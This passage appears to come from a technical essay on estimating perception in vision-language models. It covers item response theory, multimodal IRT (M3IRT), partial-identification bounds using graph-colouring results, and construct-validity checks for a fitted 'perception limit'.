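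To learn about perception itself, the evaluator has to use images of varying difficulty from outside the scenario, and then assume that the result carries over to it.

### Inferring abilities from the pattern of successes

Latent-variable models use this kind of variation to estimate hidden abilities. The most common ones come from item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests. The usual formula is

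P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Zhou and colleagues fitted this curve, where θ is ability, a is steepness and b is question difficulty. They rated difficulty in advance, whereas item response theory normally estimates it too, from the answers of many models.

Even this simple formula has an identifiability problem. Its predictions depend only on θ − b, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves them unchanged. Analysts therefore choose the zero point by convention, and an ability of 2 is meaningful only relative to the other models and questions.

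The easiest way to separate two abilities is to give each its own questions. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) wrote separate knowledge and reasoning questions for eight areas of science and used item response theory to estimate both abilities for three models. They used these estimates to predict how well agents built on the models would do at research tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, and the software around the model accounted for 1.5%. This approach is hard to apply to perception because nobody can write a question that requires only perception.

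*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier method called measurement layouts. The paper describes each task by its demands, specifies how demands and abilities together produce success, and works backwards from one system's results to its abilities. This method doesn't need separate questions or a large group of models.

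Burden and colleagues applied the method to 68 agents from a competition in which an agent had to find a reward in a simulated arena. Small rewards are harder to see, and distant ones are harder to reach. An agent that misses small rewards nearby probably sees poorly, while one that misses large rewards far away probably navigates poorly. Neither ability can make up for the other, so they multiplied the chance of seeing the reward by the chance of reaching it.

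With only 69 tasks, the estimates were rough. One agent succeeded on 54% of the tasks, and its estimated visual ability was 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1.9. The standard deviation was 0.44, so two standard deviations either way cover almost the whole scale. Another agent succeeded on 99% of the tasks, so the estimates for both its abilities were near the top of their scales. Its true abilities could be much higher, because no task was hard enough to show their limits.

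Burden and colleagues also ran a blind test. One team invented 30 synthetic agents with known abilities and simulated their results on tasks about object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. A second team, which didn't know how the agents worked, estimated their abilities and described about 75% of them correctly.

The method worked poorly when the results depended on something the model left out. One agent understood object permanence only in tasks with cups. The second team's model had no term for the type of task, so it attributed the agent's failures on other tasks to a lack of object permanence and trouble with platforms. The method also failed to detect agents that imitated object permanence with a trick, such as going to where the reward was last visible.

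For object permanence, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.28 across all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 agents built entirely from features in the model. For visual ability, the error was higher for those 13 agents, at 0.24 compared with 0.16 across all 30, so including the right features in the model doesn't guarantee a better estimate of every ability.

### Separating image, text and cross-modal ability

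In *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt to apply these ideas to vision-language models. They asked each multiple-choice question in four formats: with the image and text, with only the image, with only the text, and with neither, which left only the instructions or answer options. Removing the image provides the variation that a test with uniform demands lacks.

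They split a model's ability into four parts:

ability = base + image (if shown) + text (if shown) + cross-modal (if both are shown)

Suppose a model's ability is estimated at 1 with neither the image nor the text, 2 with the image alone, 2.5 with the text alone and 4.5 with both. The base is 1, the image adds 1 and the text adds 1.5. These sum to 3.5, so the remaining 1 is cross-modal ability. Uebayashi and colleagues split each question's difficulty in the same way. The fuller version of their statistical model, M3IRT, also gives each part of the ability its own weight for each question.

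The split relies on several added assumptions. Each part must lie between zero and a fixed maximum, so showing an image cannot lower a model's ability. But Fu and colleagues tested a model that matched points between pictures better with blank images than with real ones. The parts must also add up, with a single cross-modal term for everything that requires both image and text.

The four formats still leave the zero point of image ability undetermined. An image may help because the language model is good with images or because the image contains a strong hint, and the statistical model has a term for each. Raising every language model's image ability and weakening every question's hint to match would leave the predictions unchanged. Only the limits of zero and the maximum stop the ability estimates from all shifting up or down together, so the scores can be used to compare language models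 but not to determine how much image ability each one has.

Uebayashi and colleagues tested 24 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 900 questions from the benchmark MMMU and 1,000 each from MathVista and SEED-Bench. Their main aim was to find good questions. They doubled the size of each benchmark by adding bad questions, made by swapping images or texts, and then used their statistical model, M3IRT, to select a small subset. With a tenth of the questions from the enlarged MMMU, M3IRT ranked the 24 models much as the original benchmark did (a rank correlation of 0.89). The correlation was 0.77 with a random tenth and 0.50 with ordinary item response theory.

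This success doesn't show that the four abilities are right. Uebayashi and colleagues' model predicted individual answers about as well as ordinary item response theory, which uses only one ability, so the predictions give little reason to prefer four.

The ability estimates themselves are unstable, as two of the models show:

| Model and benchmark | Image | Text | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|
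| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MMMU | 0.78 | 4.0 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MathVista | 0.63 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SEED-Bench | 0.35 | 0.00 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, MMMU | 1.2 | 0.00 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, MathVista | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, SEED-Bench | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The maximum appears to be 4 on the first two benchmarks and 2 on SEED-Bench. Claude's text ability is at the maximum on MMMU and at zero on SEED-Bench. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a small model, has the highest cross-modal ability of all 24 models on MMMU, well above the larger models in its family, but none on SEED-Bench. Differences in what the benchmarks require are unlikely to be large enough to explain these results.

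On SEED-Bench, estimated cross-modal ability is either zero or the maximum allowed for 17 of the 21 models with published estimates. When an estimate is at the edge of its permitted range, a wider range would usually have produced a more extreme estimate, so the number depends on the limit the researchers chose.

The published formula for M3IRT also has a minus sign in front of the image, text and cross-modal abilities, so greater ability would lower the chance of success. This is probably a slip, because *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by other researchers, restates the formula with plus signs. The same paper tested M3IRT against human judgements. People labelled 3,000 questions by what was enough to answer them: the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only both together. M3IRT's labels matched the human labels for 55.8%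 of the questions. Random labels matched 25.0%, and a simple comparison of accuracy across the formats matched 41.5%.

Zhang and colleagues raised the agreement to 61.3% by adding an estimate of the evidence in each question's own image and text. They also found that M3IRT did clearly worse with answers from only four or six models. The choice of models matters too. If most of them understand molecular diagrams poorly, for example, a question may seem to need both image and text when the diagram alone would be enough.

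None of the four parts is perception in the sense used here. If a model is given the freight chart without the question, nothing indicates which bars to read. Reading the right bars therefore counts partly as cross-modal ability, which also includes reasoning that uses both image and text.

### Abilities that almost every question needs

Perception is also hard to estimate from tests made up of image questions, because every question requires some of it. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tested whether measurement layouts can estimate such an ability. They used 19,535 questions, mostly text, and had two language models rate the demands of each question from 0 to 5. Language was the extreme case, since every question required it and 97% required it at level 1 or 2.

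Nobody knows the true abilities of real models, so Prunty and colleagues created 20 synthetic agents with eight known abilities, simulated their answers and tried to recover the abilities from those answers. They did this under several rules for how abilities combine, including a compensatory rule that averages them (the averaging rule) and one partway between that and the weakest-link rule (the mixed rule). The table gives the correlation between true and estimated values for five of the abilities.

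| Ability | Questions that need it | Averaging rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrating and controlling information | 100% | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Language | 100% | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Memory for facts | 99% | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The correlations of 0.61 and 0.67 under the averaging rule are about what we should expect if the data can't separate the two abilities at all. Language and information control both enter the average for almost every question, so raising one by a point and lowering the other by a point leaves the predictions unchanged, and the data can determine only their sum. If the two abilities vary independently and by the same amount, an estimate based on the sum alone would have a correlation of about 0.71 with each of them.

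The mixed rule does better because, under this rule, an ability matters most when it is the one limiting the agent. A question that needs more language than usual can then show whether language is the weak point. However, this improvement depends on the assumption that models follow the mixed rule. Prunty and colleagues used the same rule to simulate the answers and to estimate the abilities, and they chose the mixed rule because it made the abilities easiest to recover. They acknowledge that real models may not follow it.

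The synthetic agents also differ from real models. Prunty and colleagues drew each ability from a bell curve centred on 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Across six real models, the method's average estimate was 0.29 for object permanence and 5.59 for memory for facts, both more than three standard deviations from the centre. The recovery test therefore provides little evidence about how well the method works for models with such uneven abilities. The 5.59 is also an extrapolation, because no question required any ability at level 5.

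Their model also includes a general offset, which raises or lowers the chance of success on every question. Increasing all of an agent's abilities and reducing its offset by the same amount leaves the predicted chances of success unchanged, as with perception and formatting in the freight example. When Prunty and colleagues estimated a separate offset for each agent, they could still recover its relative strengths and weaknesses (a correlation of 0.92), but hardly its overall level (0.12).

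Using one offset for all agents raised the correlation for overall level to 0.98. This worked because the synthetic agents all had the same offset. If a real model loses more answers to formatting than the others do, the method will underestimate all its abilities.

Bayesian methods like this one can hide the problem because they start with a prior, a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the data. If the data contain no information about an ability, the method returns the prior, here an estimate of 3.0 with a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 4.6, which could easily be mistaken for a measurement. Comparing the final variance with the prior's helps detect this. In the recovery test, the variance fell by at least 81% for every ability when the agents shared an offset, so the data were informative there.

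Prunty and colleagues say that their questions under-represent multimodal perception. In a test made up of image questions, every question would need perception, just as every question here needs language. To estimate perception, an evaluator would want some questions that need none of it and others that need a great deal.

### Ranges instead of single values

If the data and assumptions don't fix a single value, an evaluator can report every value they allow. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification, starting in 1990. *The Missing Corner* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) calls an end of such a range "sharp" if at least one explanation that fits the data and assumptions gives that value. Narrowing a range with two sharp ends requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

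To apply this to perception, suppose that a task has two stages, with success rates p and r. Both stages can't succeed more often than the less reliable one does. The first stage fails on a share 1 − p of tasks and the second on a share 1 − r, so at most (1 − p) + (1 − r) of the tasks involve a failure. The share on which both succeed must therefore satisfy

p + r − 1 ≤ both succeed ≤ the smaller of p and r

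The share of tasks on which both stages succeed can't be less than zero. If a model perceives correctly 90% of the time and reasons correctly 80% of the time, that share is between 70% and 80%. The product rule gives one value in this range, 72%.

We can also run the calculation backwards. If success requires both stages, and we know the end-to-end accuracy a and the reasoning accuracy r, then the perception accuracy p must satisfy

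a ≤ p ≤ a + 1 − r

### The range for a model whose perception is known

Wu and colleagues also measured perception in their graph-colouring experiments, so their results provide a test. Suppose we knew only Qwen3-VL-2B's other two scores after reinforcement learning, 18.8% end to end and 31.0% with the correct transcription. Perception accuracy would then be between 18.8% and 87.8%.

This range comes from the problems the model couldn't solve even with a correct transcription. Of the 500 problems, it solved 94 from the image and 155 from the correct transcription. If success requires both reading the graph correctly and reasoning correctly, and each problem has a fixed outcome at each stage, then the model must have read the graphs in those 94 problems correctly. It must have misread the graphs in the other 61 that it could solve from a correct transcription. For the remaining 345, its reasoning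 fails either way, so the scores don't show whether it read the graphs correctly. It may have read anywhere from none to all of them correctly, which gives a total between 94 and 439.

The earlier estimate of 61% assumes independence, which here means that the model reads the 345 graphs as well as the 155, of which it read 94 correctly. But the measured 22.6% is 113 of the 500 graphs, so by this count the model read only 19 of the 345 correctly, about 6%.

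A slightly wrong reading can still lead to a right answer, so success doesn't strictly require both stages as Wu and colleagues score them. They also sampled reasoning in a separate run, using the correct transcription, and a model can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. The exact counts are therefore only an illustration. The limits still hold for average success rates, because for any single problem the product of two probabilities is never less than their sum minus 1. Both scores also have sampling error, and allowing two standard errors at each end widens the range to roughly 15% to 93%. Testing more problems would remove this extra margin but not the 69 points between the original limits.

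Wu and colleagues' other training runs for the same model and task show how much the first caveat matters. Some runs rewarded accurate transcription, with accuracy judged by the model itself, by a stronger "teacher" model, or by comparison with the correct transcription. Others gave transcription more weight in the training calculation. All figures are percentages.

| Training run | End to end | Reasoning | Range for perception | Estimate from independence | Measured perception |
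|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.8 | 31.0 | 18.8–87.8 | 61 | 22.6 |
| Reward from the model itself | 18.4 | 27.6 | 18.4–90.8 | 67 | 21.8 |
| Reward from a teacher | 21.0 | 30.6 | 21.0–90.4 | 69 | 25.0 |
| Reward from correct transcriptions | 22.4 | 30.0 | 22.4–92.4 | 75 | 25.4 |
| Perception weight 0.1 | 17.8 | 29.8 | 17.8–88.0 | 60 | 15.4 |
| Perception weight 0.2 | 17.4 | 26.6 | 17.4–90.8 | 65 | 14.2 |
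| Perception weight 0.5 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.2–94.4 | 70 | 2.2 |

In the last three runs, measured perception lies below the range, because the model solved more graphs than it transcribed exactly. The estimate that assumes independence is far too high in all seven runs.

An evaluator can allow for lucky solutions by lowering the bottom of the range. Lucky solutions accounted for at least 11.0% of all problems in the last run. If the standard run could have had the same share, its range would start at 7.8%. Alternatively, the evaluator could count a reading as correct whenever it is good enough to solve the problem. The original lower limit would then hold, but the range would no longer apply to exact transcription.

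### Narrowing the range

The width of the range is 1 − r, the share of problems on which reasoning fails, so the better a model reasons, the more narrowly its end-to-end score bounds its perception accuracy. If a model reasons correctly 97% of the time and scores 60% end to end, its perception accuracy must be between 60% and 63%. To eliminate reasoning failures, an evaluator could pass the model's transcription to a program that always colours a graph correctly. The share of correct solutions would then equal perception accuracy, apart from lucky misreadings.

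A modest assumption can also narrow the range. Small graphs are easier at both stages, so a model's successes at the two stages probably coincide at least as often as they would by chance. If so, a is at least p × r, which makes a/r, the estimate from independence, an upper limit on perception rather than a best guess. For the standard run, the range shrinks from 18.8–87.8% to 18.8–61%.

Sorting problems by difficulty may narrow the range further. Suppose half the graphs are small, and a model reads 70% of them correctly and reasons correctly on 80%. The rest are large, and it reads 10% correctly and reasons correctly on 20%. If the two stages are independent within each size, the model solves 56% of the small graphs and 2% of the large ones. Dividing the overall solve rate of 29% by the overall reasoning rate of 50% gives 58% for perception. Dividing within each size gives 70% and 10%, which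 average to the correct 40%. This works only if size is the main reason that perception and reasoning tend to succeed on the same graphs.

Whether a wide range matters depends on the decision. In the standard run, perfect perception would raise the end-to-end score from 18.8% to about 31.0%, the model's score when given correct transcriptions. A developer can calculate this 12.2-point gain without knowing how well the model perceives now. Perfect reasoning would raise the end-to-end score to the level of perception, a gain of 0 to 69 points. A developer choosing whether to improve perception or reasoning should report this range and measure perception before deciding. Given the perception measured here, perfect reasoning would add only 3.8 points, so perception is the better target.

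### Why separate ranges may not combine

Evaluators often need to recombine several uncertain abilities, and combining the ends of their separate ranges can be misleading. In the earlier example, the hidden limit of 12 is split into knowledge and perception. If the evaluator knows only that the knowledge limit is between 13 and 60, the combination law puts the perception limit between 15 and 156. Combining the two lowest values gives a hidden limit of about 7, and combining the two highest gives about 43. Both contradict the known limit of 12, because the separate ranges omit the fact that a high knowledge limit is possible only with a low perception limit.

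Qi and Xiong study the same problem in estimating treatment effects. In one of their examples, the average outcome is between 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment and between 0.5 and 0.7 with it. Subtracting the ends of these ranges gives an effect between 0 and 0.4. But if the two averages always rise and fall together by the same amount, so that 0.3 pairs with 0.5 and 0.5 pairs with 0.7, the effect is exactly 0.2. On a graph of the two averages, the "missing corner" is the combination of extreme values that no single explanation allows.

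The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which subtraction is safe for data from several environments, such as hospitals that assign treatment differently. The theorem doesn't apply directly to perception and reasoning, but there too the evaluator should calculate the final quantity for each combination that fits the data, and only then take the lowest and highest results.

For the hidden limit of 12, that removes only some of the uncertainty. If planning and operations have a combined limit of 6, the joint limit is 4 for every allowed pair of knowledge and perception limits, so the evaluator can report a single number. If the evaluator wants to know what would happen if the model had all the knowledge it needed, the answer depends on perception alone. The joint limit could then be anywhere from 4.3 to 5.8, and the evaluator should report that range.

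## Validity: whether the estimate measures what its name says

An evaluator who calls an estimate a "perception limit" is claiming that it measures perception, and even a careful calculation can't establish that on its own.

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) gives the standard account. A construct is an attribute that we infer from behaviour because nobody can observe it directly, and construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs, and perception is one of those capabilities.

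Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a mathematics test on which many students misread the questions, which makes a low score weaker evidence of poor mathematics. They also point out that we validate an inference from a test rather than the test itself, so one score can support some inferences and not others. Chen and colleagues' constant, for example, may support predictions about similar questions without measuring perception.

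### Reliability

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that agreement between very similar methods shows reliability, while validity requires agreement between very different ones.

A 1937 study measured hunger and thirst in animals with an activity wheel. The measurements were reliable, with coefficients of 0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst, but the hunger and thirst scores correlated with each other at 0.87, so the wheel hardly distinguished the two drives. Hunger scores from a second apparatus in the study correlated with the wheel's at only 0.48, and thirst scores at only 0.33, so much of what the wheel measured was evidently specific to the wheel.

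The same could happen with perception. Suppose an evaluator fits the constant z on half of M3CoT and gets the same value from the other half. Both halves use the same multiple-choice format and prompt, and the model has the same guessing habits on both, so the two values would agree just as well if z mainly measured one of these instead of perception.

AI benchmarks often lack evidence of validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, though 47.8% of those definitions were contested. In 61.2%, the target was a composite of several abilities. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The percentages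 are approximate because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52).

Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to measure the parts of a composite ability separately. If a task requires background knowledge, for example, they recommend testing that knowledge directly and adjusting the task score accordingly. Chen and colleagues attempt this for knowledge with their division method. No separate test cleanly isolates perception of ordinary images, so evaluators need other evidence that an estimate measures perception.

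### A perfect fit to the wrong rule

A good fit does not show that an estimate measures the ability it is named for. Suppose the weakest-link rule is true and a model's hidden limit is 6. An evaluator tests the model on the same images with two kinds of question, and its planning limit is 3 for the first kind and 12 for the second. The joint limit is the lower of the hidden and planning limits, so it is 3 for the first kind and 6 for the second.

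The evaluator believes in the combination law and fits

1/B = N/p + z

where B is the joint limit and p is the planning limit. The two results give 1/3 = N/3 + z and 1/6 = N/12 + z. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 1/6 = N/4, so N = 2/3 and z = 1/9. The formula matches both results exactly, but it puts the hidden limit at 9 instead of 6.

| Planning limit | True joint limit | Joint limit from the fitted formula |
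|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 24 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Unlimited | 6 | 9 |

No improvement in planning would raise the joint limit above 6, but a developer who trusts the formula would expect better planning to raise it towards 9.

Adding data to the fit doesn't necessarily help. If the evaluator includes the result at a planning limit of 6 and fits a straight line to the three reciprocals, the estimated hidden limit rises to 12, twice the true value. The fitted and true reciprocals still have a correlation of 0.94, so the fit would look convincing on a plot.

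### Four checks for a "perception limit"

The first check is whether the estimate predicts results on tasks the evaluator didn't use to fit it. The evaluator must fix every constant before seeing the new results. In the example, a test at a planning limit of 6 would reveal the mistake, because the formula predicts a joint limit of 4.5 and the model reaches 6. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different behaviours than about similar ones. Predicting how well a model answers open-ended questions about scientific diagrams would therefore be better evidence than predicting its scores on more multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark.

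A failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The estimate may not measure perception, the combination law may be false, or the experiment may have accidentally changed something else. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise their theory after such a failure, but require new data to test the revision. An evaluator who fits a new constant for a new "scenario" hasn't explained the failure until that constant also predicts other results.

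The estimate should also agree with direct tests of perception, such as tests of how faint a pattern a model can detect. These tests usually have their own scales, so the evaluator may only be able to check whether both methods rank a group of models in the same order. The estimate should agree more closely with these tests than with tests of reasoning in text. We should expect some correlation with reasoning, because stronger models tend to be better at both perception and reasoning. But if the estimate correlates at 0.5 with direct tests of perception and at 0.8 with text-only reasoning, "perception limit" is probably the wrong name.

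A test of "social intelligence" failed in this way in 1936. In the part of the data that Campbell and Fiske reproduce, its subtests correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness.

An estimate of perception should also fall when the evaluator degrades the images, for example by blurring them. If it doesn't, the model may not need the images to answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk, for which "gray" is a good guess even without the image. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists answers that stay the same when the image is completely blurred among the known failures of vision-language models.

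The same check can show that a direct test is faulty. Zhang used internal features to match marked points in two pictures of the same scene. With InternVL3.5-8B, 80.4% of the matches were right. When Zhang replaced everything except the drawn markers with grey, 78.0% were still right, so the matches depended mostly on the markers. Zhang therefore used images without markers for the main comparison.

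However, a bad estimate can pass this check. Suppose blurring lowers the true hidden limit in the example from 6 to 4 while the planning limit stays at 12. If the evaluator keeps N at 2/3 and fits z again, the estimated hidden limit falls from 9 to about 5.1. The estimate falls as it should, but both values are too high. The overall score on the questions would also pass, since blurring lowers it.

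The last check is whether the estimate stays the same when only the reasoning gets harder. Suppose the evaluator asks harder questions about the same images, and the planning limit drops from 12 to 8 and then to 6, while the true joint limit stays at 6. With N still at 2/3, the estimated hidden limit rises from 9 to 12 and then to 18. The evaluator would conclude that the model's perception had doubled, even though only the reasoning got harder. This check is demanding because the questions must differ in reasoning but need exactly the same information from the image.

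### Which checks Chen and colleagues ran

In *RBF++*, Chen and colleagues did not fully carry out any of the four checks on their estimates for images.

| Check | What they did |
|---|---|
| Predicts results on unseen tasks | Reported a fit to M3CoT but no prediction for another benchmark |
| Agrees with direct tests of perception | Ran no separate test of perception |
| Falls when images are degraded | Used no degraded images |
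| Stays the same when only reasoning gets harder | Varied the reasoning but did not estimate the constant again |

The questions that the model wrote for itself came closest to the first check, but they tested whether the 90% boundary as a whole picked out questions the model could answer, which doesn't validate the perception term. Chen and colleagues could have fixed the constants on M3CoT and used them to predict results on OlympiadBench, another benchmark with images that they list among their test sets.

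In the last check, they varied the number of reasoning steps in the prompt on M3CoT. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate number. They attribute this to a trade-off in which more steps make each step simpler but the plan longer. That explanation assumes the perception constant is fixed, so it can't be evidence that the constant stayed fixed.

They also report, in support of their framework, that boundaries on M3CoT had a strong linear correlation with accuracy on the same benchmark across five vision-language models. But a model that answers more questions correctly will usually have a higher boundary, whatever ability is responsible. The two measures are too similar for their agreement to show validity.

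Estimates of perception made with the product rule failed the second check because they were far higher than the measured value on Wu and colleagues' graph-colouring task.

### Why failures are weaker evidence than successes

The fitted formula can also lead to a false claim that a model can't do something. For a planning limit of 6, it gives a joint limit of 4.5, so an evaluator might report that the model can't solve problems at level 5. A few correct answers at level 5 would refute this if luck and shortcuts were unlikely to explain them. Failures can't refute a claim of ability so easily, because a model may fail for reasons unrelated to that ability.

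Problems with the answer format can also lower a score. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) examined 512 average scores of AI agents in different configurations. Sixteen were below 2 out of 100, and 12 of those came from configurations that gave the model no standard way to submit answers or use tools. In another case, adding a "skill", a set of extra instructions, lowered GPT-5.6-sol's score on one benchmark from about 62 to between 12 and 14, probably because the skill overrode the required answer format. Regrading the saved answers with more lenient rules can help separate such failures from a real lack of ability.

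The model may also have had too few tries or too little time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with much larger token budgets than usual. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though they used only 12 of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many subjects, an increase from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. The gain was only 0.3 points on a medical benchmark and on one of the two software benchmarks.

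McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers per run. Compared with the first submission alone, this added from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when they didn't. The larger gain comes partly from rejecting wrong guesses, which a model can't do for a user who doesn't know the answer. Even the smaller gain is too high, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct.

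A budget large enough for one generation of models may be too small for the next. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the newer ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. FrontierMath doesn't isolate perception, which may gain less from a larger budget. In *Humanity's First Exam*, more reasoning helped much less with images than with mathematics.

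Failures on images have other possible causes. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that models had clearly captured the visual information even when they gave the answer their language habits favoured. But the two remedies it tested improved the models' use of the image by at most 3.8%, so information inside a model isn't necessarily easy to use. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that a model can fail to recognise a concept that its vision and language parts have each learned. This can happen if the concept was missing from the paired images and text used to train the two parts together.

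A failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the information either. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), more flexible probes trained on more objects recovered exact counts that simpler probes had missed.

### Showing that a model can't do something

Psychologists have long had to decide whether a failure reflects a lack of competence (what someone knows or can do) or only a problem with performance (what they do on a particular occasion). Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines.

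Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. In psychologists' experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at supported ones, which suggests that they expected the floating objects to fall. Chimpanzees, similarly, might fail to learn English only because they can't produce the sounds, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar. Because signing doesn't require speech sounds, his failure was better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a language than a failure to speak English would have been.

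Limiting the available answers can also distort the estimate. Image-recognition networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels when they called patterns of visual noise a "crossword puzzle", which makes the answer less absurd than it seems. When people had to choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

Firestone's example of a convincing inability in machines is a study that trained nine networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes were touching or whether one was inside the other, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Blurry vision didn't explain the failure, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. The networks' success on the other relations makes it unlikely that the general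 set-up was at fault. This is strong evidence about those older networks, but not about current vision-language models.

An evaluator of perception can likewise enlarge the images, vary the prompt and answer format, and allow more attempts until the score stops rising. The model should also succeed on control questions with the same format and reasoning but an easier image. If it still fails all of 300 independent attempts at the test questions with a given set-up, its success rate with that set-up is below 1%, with 95% confidence.

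A little training might change the result, and it can be hard to tell whether the training revealed an ability or created one. Zhang found that training Qwen3-VL-8B more freely to match parts of objects changed how the same few comparison components directed their attention. Copying only the new attention patterns into the original model recovered between 21% and 51% of the improvement. Much of the ability may have been close to usable already, but the rest of the gain depended on other changes.

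An estimated perception limit is weaker evidence of inability than 300 observed failures, because it can be misleading for all the same reasons and also depends on the combination law and the fitted constants being correct.
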